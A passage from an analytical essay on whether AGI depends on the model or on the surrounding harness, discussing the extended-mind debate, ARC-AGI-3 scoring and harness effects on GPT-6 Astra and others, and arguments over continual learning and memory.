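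*Agentic Large Language Models* applies this to AI and compares the stored facts and logs in a harness to a notebook. An agent could also keep a map of its surroundings in a file, and that knowledge would then belong to the system rather than the model.

An agent with external memory may not meet Otto's conditions. *The Library Theorem* (2026) argues that a model with an indexed file system is "a different cognitive system", but only if it consults the files, and a model can bypass them when its weights already supply an answer. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) adds that the memory must be fast. It argues that a store inside the agent's own process, which responds in about 100 microseconds, can count as working memory, while a store on a network, which takes about 110 milliseconds, is only a tool. Clark and Chalmers would probably reject this condition, because they have no doubt that Lucy, a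 woman whose brain retrieves memories slowly and inefficiently, believes what she remembers.

The trust condition is more troublesome, because an agent that automatically believes its notes also believes the wrong ones. A bookkeeping agent would do better to check its notes against the bank account, but that would make it less like Otto.

The main reply to Clark and Chalmers, Adams and Aizawa's *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, argues that the extended mind rests on a fallacy, since one thing can be closely connected to another without being part of it. Nerve cells make muscles contract, for example, but they aren't part of the muscles. The paper opens with a joke about the same mistake, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Adams and Aizawa think a process is cognitive because of its own nature, and in particular because it involves "non-derived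 content". A stop sign means "stop" only because people agreed that it would, but a thought about a tree, they argue, has its meaning without any such agreement. The words in Otto's notebook have derived content, like the stop sign.

Adams and Aizawa concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what counts as cognitive. Menary replies in *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010) that they therefore lack the theory of content their position needs. Their criterion is even harder to apply to AI because philosophers disagree about whether anything inside a language model has meaning of its own. If nothing does, neither the model nor its notes count as cognitive under the criterion, so it gives no reason to test the model rather than the whole system.

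Most definitions of AGI don't require settling this dispute. Adams and Aizawa don't deny that Otto gets to the museum, and a definition based on what a system can do requires only that. But their warning about connection applies to tests, because a system's success doesn't show which part produced it. With the harness that replays human moves, for example, the model contributes nothing to the success.

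Otto's case suggests a way to decide which parts of a system should count when judging whether it is AGI. He wrote the notebook himself, he uses it for everything, and it will help him with things he hasn't thought of yet. A general memory that an agent fills with its own notes is similar. A harness that an engineer tuned to one kind of task is more like a friend who has been to the museum and tells Otto how to get there.

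### What people may use in a test

The people who tried ARC-AGI-3 were members of the public, with no instructions, no outside tools and one attempt at each game. Denying AI models tools as well may not make the comparison fair, because a person has working memory, while a model can use earlier moves only if software puts them back into its context window. ARC Prize's basic set-up does carry the model's replies forward, but removing everything else may still take away something that the people kept.

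Elaborate harnesses can unfairly favour the AI system. *Tycho* (2026) acknowledges that its tools and memory format reflect the structure of the games it plays, and that its developers could practise on the public games while the people in the comparison could not. It says that a strict test would freeze the harness and then use games that nobody had seen.

People use tools and other aids at work. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the memory and skills that developers now store outside a model's weights to writing and printing, which let people stop keeping everything in their heads. One reader of an essay by Benjamin Todd pointed out that a mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and still more with mathematical software. There may therefore be no single human level to compare a model with. *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology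 site Huxiu, suggests reporting a model's ability as a curve across set-ups instead of one number. The idea is borrowed from biology, where the same genes produce different traits in different environments.

How much help a model should get from the system around it depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that AI can do people's jobs, the AI and the people should both have the tools they would normally use. If the claim is that AI learns new things as well as people do, the model can have a general harness, but not one prepared for the test tasks, unless the people get similar coaching.

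### Is the raw intelligence already there?

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd rejects the integration argument for two reasons. First, some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, which a better harness wouldn't close. Second, even if only the harness were missing, building it is a big part of the challenge, and there is no AGI until someone has built it.

When GPT-5.4 was current, Todd wrote that AI was worse than almost everyone at managing projects longer than a couple of days, finding its way around visually, and dealing with people trying to cheat it. It was also poor at learning from experience beyond about a week and at knowing how confident to be. He doesn't say which of these weaknesses are gaps in raw skill. An agent might need only better records to manage a project that runs for weeks, but a notes folder probably wouldn't help it recognise a new scam.

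The best answer to his second step is that a capable enough model could build its own scaffolding. If it can do so for unfamiliar tasks without human help, engineers no longer have to build the missing parts separately. Astra's results in Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment are a real but narrow example. Supporters can answer the first step by saying that a gap may look like missing skill until someone adds the right part, as happened with Opus 4.6 on one game.

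But better models also closed gaps. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 without a harness. Astra now scores 99.9% with a simple harness that preserves its reasoning between moves, so both the weights and the software changed between the two results. Todd may well have been right about the models of early 2026, even if supporters of the integration argument are right about some later models.

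Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment also supports Todd on one point. The two revisions raised scores by 8.4 points on the games the models had learned from, but by only 2.8 on the others, which is too small a gain to rule out chance. The models could have kept an earlier version of their harness, but in 54 revisions none did. Choosing whichever version had scored best on the five practice games would have kept the original in nine of the 27 runs and raised the average gain to 4.5 points. The models couldn't have applied this rule in full, because they never received practice scores for their final version. Some of the failure may therefore come from a missing part, a step that tests the last change before accepting it. But never keeping an earlier version looks more like poor judgement, which is a missing skill.

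## How much does the surrounding software change a model's results?

Running the same weights in two harnesses is the most direct test of the integration argument. ARC Prize did this in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. Understanding this gap requires knowing how the games work, how ARC Prize scores them, and what each harness lets the model remember.

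### The games and the people who played them

Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid, and each cell has one of 16 colours. On every turn the player sees the grid and then presses one of a few keys, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so players have to rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes and gravity. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

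There are 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private for a competition. The semi-private games aren't fully private because ARC Prize has to send them to the companies whose models it tests.

To find out how well people play, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the test only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each game. A typical player doesn't finish them all. The human baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it. This leaves out players who got stuck, so on the harder levels the baseline probably reflects the better players.

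OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The forum user momom2 called the contrast between "100%" for humans and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning ARC Prize chose its statistics to get a striking result. The accusation seems too harsh, since ARC Prize published its rules, but the 100% baseline is clearly harder to match than readers might expect from the word "human".

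### How the score works

ARC Prize measures how many moves a player needs, compared with the baseline. If people need h moves for a level and the AI needs a, then:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The cap of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the cap too, which would allow 132%. But its text gives 115% as the maximum, and *Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent that plays these games, applies the cap after squaring.)

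Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the AI completes the first k, level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on:

game score = min( (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + k·Sₖ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) )

S₁ to Sₖ are the level scores. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 20 moves each, and an AI completes the first three in 20, 40 and 10 moves before getting stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 1.15. The first fraction is 6/15, or 40%, which is the most anyone can get for completing three levels. The second fraction is (1 + 0.5 + 3.45) / 15, or 33%. The AI's score for the game is the smaller of the two, 33%. The overall result is the average over all games.

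Only moves in the game count toward the score, so an AI can reason for an hour between moves, or run a program that simulates the game, without losing points. Software that helps a model think between moves can therefore raise its score a lot.

The scoring rules have changed once, on 14 April 2026. Until then, the baseline was the second-best human player and the cap was 1.0, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline depended too much on single, unusually efficient runs. ARC Prize also replaced fifteen of the public games with new versions that day, so *Workspace Optimization* (2026) warns that comparing scores from before and after the date mixes up changes in the agents, the games and the scoring.

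### What the standard harness discards

ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately simple. It gives the model the grid and instructions to choose a move and try to win the game. It carries the model's entire visible reply forward to the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes. But the version OpenAI examined in July discarded the private reasoning that a model produces before it replies, and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit allows about 42 grids at most, and people need around 50 moves for one level of a public game.

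Earlier in the year, ARC Prize had blamed poor scores mostly on the models. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what this meant for the game as a whole. They also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Frogger, and sometimes finished a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 moves with a wrong theory of what clicking did, applied the theory to the second level, and never recovered.

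OpenAI suspected the harness when its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that Sol had to work out the game afresh before every move because it could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. OpenAI then turned on two settings available to any paying developer. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other compacts old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

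OpenAI doesn't give a score for each setting on its own, so it isn't clear how much either contributed. The company also had a motive to publish, because five days earlier ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had announced that a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic held the record with 30.2%. ARC Prize later tested the same two settings itself. Without that test, OpenAI's result would have been only a promising lead.

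François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer, but not harnesses built for this test or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that models might then compete under unequal conditions, but finds this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This seems like the right place to draw the line, because retaining a model's earlier reasoning gives it no hints about the games.

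OpenAI's result partly weakens ARC Prize's earlier diagnosis. A player who forgets every plan will struggle to apply the lessons of one level to the next, but forgetting is a poorer explanation for mistaking a new game for Frogger. Sol also scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester even when it kept its reasoning.

### Astra in two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games with both its standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" harness, which retains the model's reasoning and uses compaction. It ran the test at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

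| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness changed the score by at least 35 points at every level of effort, and by 80 points at low effort. When its reasoning was retained, Astra did about equally well however much it thought before each move. When its reasoning was not retained, more thinking helped a great deal, presumably because the model had to reconstruct its understanding of the game each time. The higher-scoring runs also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the standard harness. In the cases Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took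 less than a third of the time.

Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but its policy is to use a single run without averaging, so the difference may be partly chance. Another possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

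Putting Sol and Astra together gives a rough two-by-two comparison of model and harness:

| | Standard harness | Reasoning retained and history compacted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (semi-private), 13.3% (public) | 38.3% (public) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (semi-private) | 99.9% (semi-private) |

In the standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra added 55 points. Changing only the harness added 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra, which reached the maximum score and so couldn't have gained more. So both the model and the harness matter a lot.

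News coverage often compared 99.9% with 7.8%, but those scores differ in both the model and the surrounding software. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison and says the fair one is 62.7% with 7.8%. However, its headline overstates the harness's role. Sol scored 38.3% with much the same features, so reaching 99.9% also required the better model.

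A weakness of the table is that nobody has published a score for Sol on the semi-private games with its reasoning retained. The public and semi-private games aren't directly comparable, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself on which are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public set as "materially easier", while ARC Prize's testing policy says that the public set is harder and that it expects higher scores on the semi-private one. Sol did better on the public games, in line with the paper. The Decoder's headline comparison also mixes the two sets, with Sol's 38.3% coming from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the semi-private ones.

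For Astra, at least, these results support the integration argument. Adding the missing part, memory of the model's own thinking, closed almost the entire gap without changing the weights. The harness didn't tell Astra how to play, so it resembles Otto's notebook more than a friend who gives Otto directions. But this memory only has to last for one game, which is much less demanding than remembering a customer for months.

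For Sol, the same part closed less than a third of the gap between 13.3% and 100%. Weaker models may need other parts as well. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 completed every level of the 25 public games in the company's harness, which let it search a log of past moves and run its own code. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts during the games. This is a vendor's own result, and the published code includes components written for these games, so the harness isn't quite as general as the company advertises. Still, the result is at least plausible, because Opus 5 also reached 100% on the public games with *Tycho*.

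A model that writes a maze solver and uses it to get through a maze efficiently has done something impressive, but with help that the human players didn't have. Retained reasoning, by contrast, only gives the model a form of memory, which the human players already had.

### Why ARC Prize reports both scores and doesn't claim AGI

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness compares models that all have the same minimal interface and must decide for themselves what to write down, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness too.

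This belief has some merit. Astra could put anything in its notes, so part of its lower score may reflect poor judgement about what it would need later, and a good employee needs the same judgement when handing over a job to a colleague. But it's strange to require this of AI when nobody required it of the human players. The Provider Adapter is the fairer test of whether Astra can learn a new game as efficiently as people do. In that harness, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

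That result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need more moves than people even once it could finish the games. It now says that frontier models are nearly all-or-nothing: once a model understands how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a person. Other companies soon had high scores too. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Some smaller models from the same autumn, including Claude Haiku 5.5, scored below 3%. The list doesn't give the harness for each score, so it can't show whether those models lack ability or only memory.

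Even so, ARC Prize says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize gives two reasons. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are also a narrow sample of what people can learn, because they have a fixed format, rules that always work the same way, and definite goals, while real situations are more complex and open-ended.

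ARC Prize is already planning a harder test, but it never promised that this one would be enough, which weakens the charge that it is moving the goalposts. It bases its definition of AGI on learning as efficiently as people do. A system that failed these games would fall short of that definition, but a system that passes them can still be slow to learn other things, such as how to handle a difficult customer.

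### Other comparisons with the same model

To find out whether harnesses matter as much outside ARC-AGI-3, researchers have to change the harness and nothing else. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, describes a way to do this. It keeps the tasks, model, context window and time limit the same, and divides the variation in scores into four parts: the effect of the model, the effect of the harness, the effect of particular combinations of the two, and differences between repeated runs. Most published comparisons are less carefully controlled.

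Many of them concern programming, where an agent has to fix faults in real software. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects several:

- Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code, the harness that Anthropic sells.
- On another test, SWE-bench Verified, the choice of harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.
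- On a smaller version of that test, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard found a difference of nearly 48 points for a single model.

These gaps are often larger than the 2 to 4 points that papers present as meaningful progress between models. The largest gaps call for some caution, because if a model scores 48 points lower in one harness, the most likely explanation may be that the harness is broken for that model, for instance because it parses the model's tool calls incorrectly. The low score would then understate the model's ability, but it wouldn't show that a clever harness can add 48 points to a score that was already fair.

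Small studies can also exaggerate the effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o solved four more tasks in its best harness than in its worst, but with so few tasks, none of the differences between the best and worst harness was statistically significant. One harness did come last for all three models, which is some evidence of a real effect.

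Other comparisons found a smaller effect. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6% of a set of programming tasks across three harnesses. Some of that difference may come from mixing the two versions of Opus. A very simple harness did nearly as well as an elaborate one, and the survey concludes that the number of features in a harness doesn't predict how well it works. Changing the model made a much bigger difference. In one harness, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%.

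Some of a model's behavior also stays similar across harnesses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models on 642 programming tasks in three harnesses. One model, Inkling, spent 42–51% of its time reading and searching in every harness, but it scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two.

No harness is best for every model. *SciWorkBench* (2026) tested four models on scientific work in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and found that the same harness helped some and hurt others. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 combinations in which the ranking of the models reversed between harnesses. This makes it hard to say how capable a model is "by itself". One could report its best score in any general harness, but that score is only a lower limit on what the model can do, because someone might build a better harness.

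### Do better models need less help?

If harnesses mainly make up for weaknesses in the model, they should matter less as models improve. The programming results fit this. In the same survey, GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, a much wider spread than for the Claude Opus models. However, the survey took these figures from different sources, and GPT-4o and the Claude Opus models weren't tested with the same harnesses.

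Brockman gave a more striking example in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. During 2026, OpenAI staff had painstakingly written "skills", which are instructions that show a model how to do things the company's way. Brockman said that a number of these are now "net negative" for Astra's performance, because it can find better approaches than the written ones. He compared such scaffolding to training wheels, which help at first but later get in the way. He gave no figures and was promoting a new model, so this is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests. But his claim makes sense, because detailed instructions can keep a model from using a better approach.

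Astra also built some of its own scaffolding. ARC Prize tested it in PRO-LONG, a more advanced harness that let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat, one to predict the guards' patrols, and finally one to compare its predictions with what happened. People still provided the place to run code and store files.

Across Brockman's example and ARC Prize's results, Astra did worse with OpenAI's instructions but much better with its reasoning retained. These results are compatible because the two harness features supply different information. A better model can often work out how to do something without instructions, but it can't fully recover what it had already tried and concluded once that reasoning is gone. Better models may therefore need less advice without needing less memory.

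OpenAI's own plans for Astra support the same conclusion. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said each round of compaction can lose details, such as why an attempted repair failed. In Codex, Astra can instead keep notes from one context window to the next and search its earlier windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature and said it would become the default for Astra within weeks.

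## Is missing memory a software problem or a failure to learn?

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent has chased overdue invoices for six months. If it keeps good notes, it can look up what every customer promised. A human assistant would have those records too, but would also have learned which excuses to believe and when a phone call works better than a third e-mail. Supporters of the integration argument see memory as something engineers can add to a finished model. Their critics think that keeping records is the easy part, and that models cannot improve with experience.

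### What AI systems use for memory

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of memory, and four of them matter here. Working memory holds what someone is thinking about at the moment, such as the amount due while writing a payment reminder. Episodic memory holds particular events, such as a customer's angry call on Tuesday. Factual (or semantic) memory holds general knowledge, such as the fact that this customer's head office approves all payments. Skill memory is the know-how that lets someone do a task better, often without being able to explain why.

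AI systems use the context window as working memory. The model can also pick up patterns from it, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, it can pick up the tone the bookkeeper prefers after two or three corrections. But if the window holds a million tokens and the agent reads and writes 50,000 a day, the window is full after 20 working days. Very long contexts are also expensive and, according to *A Definition of AGI*, can overload the model's attention. When the session ends, the model loses whatever it picked up.

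Compaction lets a long job continue, but the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. The summary may record that a customer disputes the March invoice but leave out the reason. The model writes the next summary from this one, so the reason is permanently lost unless the harness saved the original messages.

Searchable notes can supply episodes and facts. In a common design, the agent writes a note after each call or e-mail, and the harness converts it into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness does the same with each new message, finds the notes with the closest lists and copies those notes into the context window. Unlike summarizing, this preserves the original wording for as long as anyone wants. However, the agent never sees a note that the search misses. A message about invoice 4471 might not bring up a note that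 the owner of the business being billed is in hospital, although a human assistant would think of it before sending a stern reminder. Notes also go out of date and contradict each other.

The remaining method changes the weights themselves. Developers collect examples of good work, measure how far the model's output is from them, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They can also use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Because a large model has billions of weights, developers often use a cheaper technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *A Definition of AGI* suggests as a possible basis for long-term memory. It leaves a table of weights W alone and trains a small correction to it:

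W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B could have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A could have 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they would contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. It is therefore practical for a company to store a separate correction for each client and load the right one when an agent starts work.

Weight updates are the most natural way to supply skill, because the model doesn't have to look anything up. But training on new examples can damage older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, an agent that has practised writing stern reminders may get worse at writing friendly ones. The model also usually can't identify the source of something it learned, and deleting one fact from the weights is much harder than deleting a saved note.

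### Memory as a tenth of the AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* makes the clearest case that AGI requires lasting memory. It defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and it scores AI on ten abilities worth ten points each. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests, and nearly all major intelligence tests now follow it in some form.

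| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storage means taking in new information from recent experience and keeping it. The sample tasks include recalling the name of someone the user met yesterday, summarising the end of yesterday's novel draft, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard that came up earlier in the week. Retrieval means using stored knowledge fluently and without inventing facts, so a model can earn points for it from its training alone. GPT-5 got four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for avoiding invented facts.

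In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only these two models. Newer models would probably score higher on several rows, but their storage score would depend largely on whether the graders count notes as memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and document search "capability contortions", meaning that a system uses one of its strengths to cover for a weakness. In their view, search hides that a model can't reliably recall what is already in its weights and has no growing store of its own experience. But an agent that searched a well-kept notes folder could answer most of the sample questions about yesterday, and a grader who looked only at the answers would have to give it the points.

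The balance sheet is harder to handle with notes. The agent can easily find the text of the new standard, but it may need practice to apply it well to untidy accounts.

### Is memory one gap or a bar to AGI?

GPT-5 fell 43 points short of full marks. Memory storage accounted for ten of those points, so a perfect memory would have raised its total only to 67. More than half of the shortfall came from speed, working memory, vision and hearing, where the model mostly had trouble with images and sound. If the points simply add up, the integration argument was wrong about GPT-5, because adding memory would still have left it 33 points short of AGI.

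Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total, however. They say that a system with a score of 90% and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia that severely limits it, and they recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, builds this warning into the total. With GPT-5's other nine scores held fixed, the two averages respond to better memory very differently:

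| Score for memory storage | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% |
| 100% | 67% | 61% |

Under the geometric mean, raising a system's memory score from 0% to 1% adds 39 points to its overall score, and raising it from 1% to 100% adds another 22. Memory's effect on the overall score therefore depends mostly on whether the system has any lasting memory at all. If a grader gave an agent even a few points for its notes folder, the barrier to AGI would largely disappear, although the agent might still be very bad at learning a job.

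The size of the penalty also depends on technical choices that have little to do with intelligence. Fourati, for example, replaced GPT-5's zero with one millionth of full marks. Using one thousandth instead would have raised the geometric mean from 16% to about 31%, though no memory test is precise enough to distinguish the two values. The penalty also depends on how the abilities are divided. Older versions of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory treated storage and retrieval as a single ability. GPT-5 would have scored 20% on that combined ability, and its geometric mean over the resulting nine abilities would have been 54% instead of zero.

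Fourati's stricter measure gives GPT-5 24% instead of 58%. He defends it by pointing out that 24% is closer to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle test, where two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because those puzzles don't require remembering anything from one day to the next, so they can't show that a missing long-term memory deserves a heavy penalty.

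A better reason to doubt the strict averages is that they treat every ability as equally indispensable. A blind person would get zero for visual processing, and so zero overall, but can still be a lawyer or a mathematician. Losing the ability to form new memories does far more damage to a working life. No averaging formula captures this, because the difference depends on how much of what people do relies on each ability.

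### Patel's case for learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, thinks most valuable work relies on learning. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his show to tidy up transcripts, suggest clips and help him write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the models 5 out of 10 at them. His main complaint was that they didn't improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, and he never had to design special training for each part of their work. Patel thinks this ability to learn is mainly why people are useful, more than their raw intelligence.

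He compares the usual way of improving a model's instructions to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. A student plays until her first mistake, then the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns to play from the notes, however good they become. The comparison works because playing an instrument is a skill, and the notes contain only facts about it.

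Patel did see models learn within a session. After he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, it made good suggestions for the next one. The model lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summarizing the session (compaction) didn't solve the problem. He found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement that had taken a lot of joint work, because the summary left out the reason for it.

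Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have gone away. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

### Lambert's reply, and a third view

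Nathan Lambert, who researches how to train language models, replied in his newsletter Interconnects that this is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thinks that AI systems will learn continually without learning the way people do, just as aircraft fly without being built like birds. In his view, Patel's models did poorly because nobody had given them enough information. Almost no one has collected everything relevant to their job in a form that a model can read. Lambert cited an estimate that all the writing on Interconnects came to only 500,000 tokens, which would have fitted into the largest context windows of 2025, but he admitted that he had never tried putting it all into one.

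He expected better tools for managing such material in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in about 2027. He also called the AI of 2025 "a form of AGI" that better context and memory would soon improve a lot. His view is close to the integration argument, except that he thinks the missing parts would improve an existing AGI rather than complete one.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel could collect good examples of his edits and put them into the context at the start of each session. For essays, Lambert and Mowshowitz are probably right. By Patel's account, a few corrected paragraphs were enough to improve the next one, so saving those paragraphs should preserve most of the benefit. Writing style is also fully visible in text, while much of what an employee learns is not. Lambert's solution requires someone to record things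 that people absorb without noticing.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Patel for a different reason in a comment on the essay. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models judge their own results less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt considers both to be differences of degree. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet made this into an easy-to-use product.

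Greenblatt also argued that models won't soon learn as efficiently as the best people do. By his estimate, a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while AI companies would soon use 10²⁷ to train one model, over 3,000 times as many. If models could learn as much as people do from each experience, using the same amount of computation, this much training would almost immediately make them vastly superhuman. He therefore expected AI to automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning on the job. Until then, AI could compensate by practising far more than any person and using what one model learned in every copy.

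If Greenblatt is right, missing memory is partly a software problem and partly a failure to learn. Engineers would have to build a loop that collects feedback, evaluates it and retrains the model. That loop is software around the model, as the integration argument implies, but running it changes the model's weights. Today's models would then be good enough only as a starting point for retraining.

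In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) reviewed the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points and concluded that ordinary engineering could probably deal with all of them except memory storage. They expected storage to require a breakthrough comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024, but smaller than the transformer, the network design that made modern language models possible. Khoja, who had also worked on *A Definition of AGI*, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

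This only mildly contradicts the integration argument's premise that engineers can add the missing parts without a fundamental discovery. OpenAI released its first reasoning model less than two years after ChatGPT, so a breakthrough of that size need not take long.

Leading researchers disagree about how close continual learning is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that it is a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more hopeful, and Khoja and Hiscott quote him suggesting that a model could update its weights while it works through a context. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He bases this on continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop, which regularly resets a few little-used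 units in a network. But the algorithm is mainly meant to keep networks able to learn new things, which is a different problem from preserving what a large language model already knows. Sutton also has a financial interest in optimism, because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

### How to tell storage from learning

Patel was describing his own experience and Lambert was making a forecast. To test who is right, researchers could give four versions of one model the same long series of related jobs, such as six months of invoices for one company: one version without memory, one with notes, one with weight updates, and one with both. People would do the same jobs, and the researchers would compare how much each had improved by the last month, excluding cases that only required looking up a fact. If the version with notes improved as fast as the people, this would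 support Lambert. If only the versions with weight updates kept up, the model would have been missing something other than storage. A few unrelated tasks at the end would show whether the updates had damaged other abilities.

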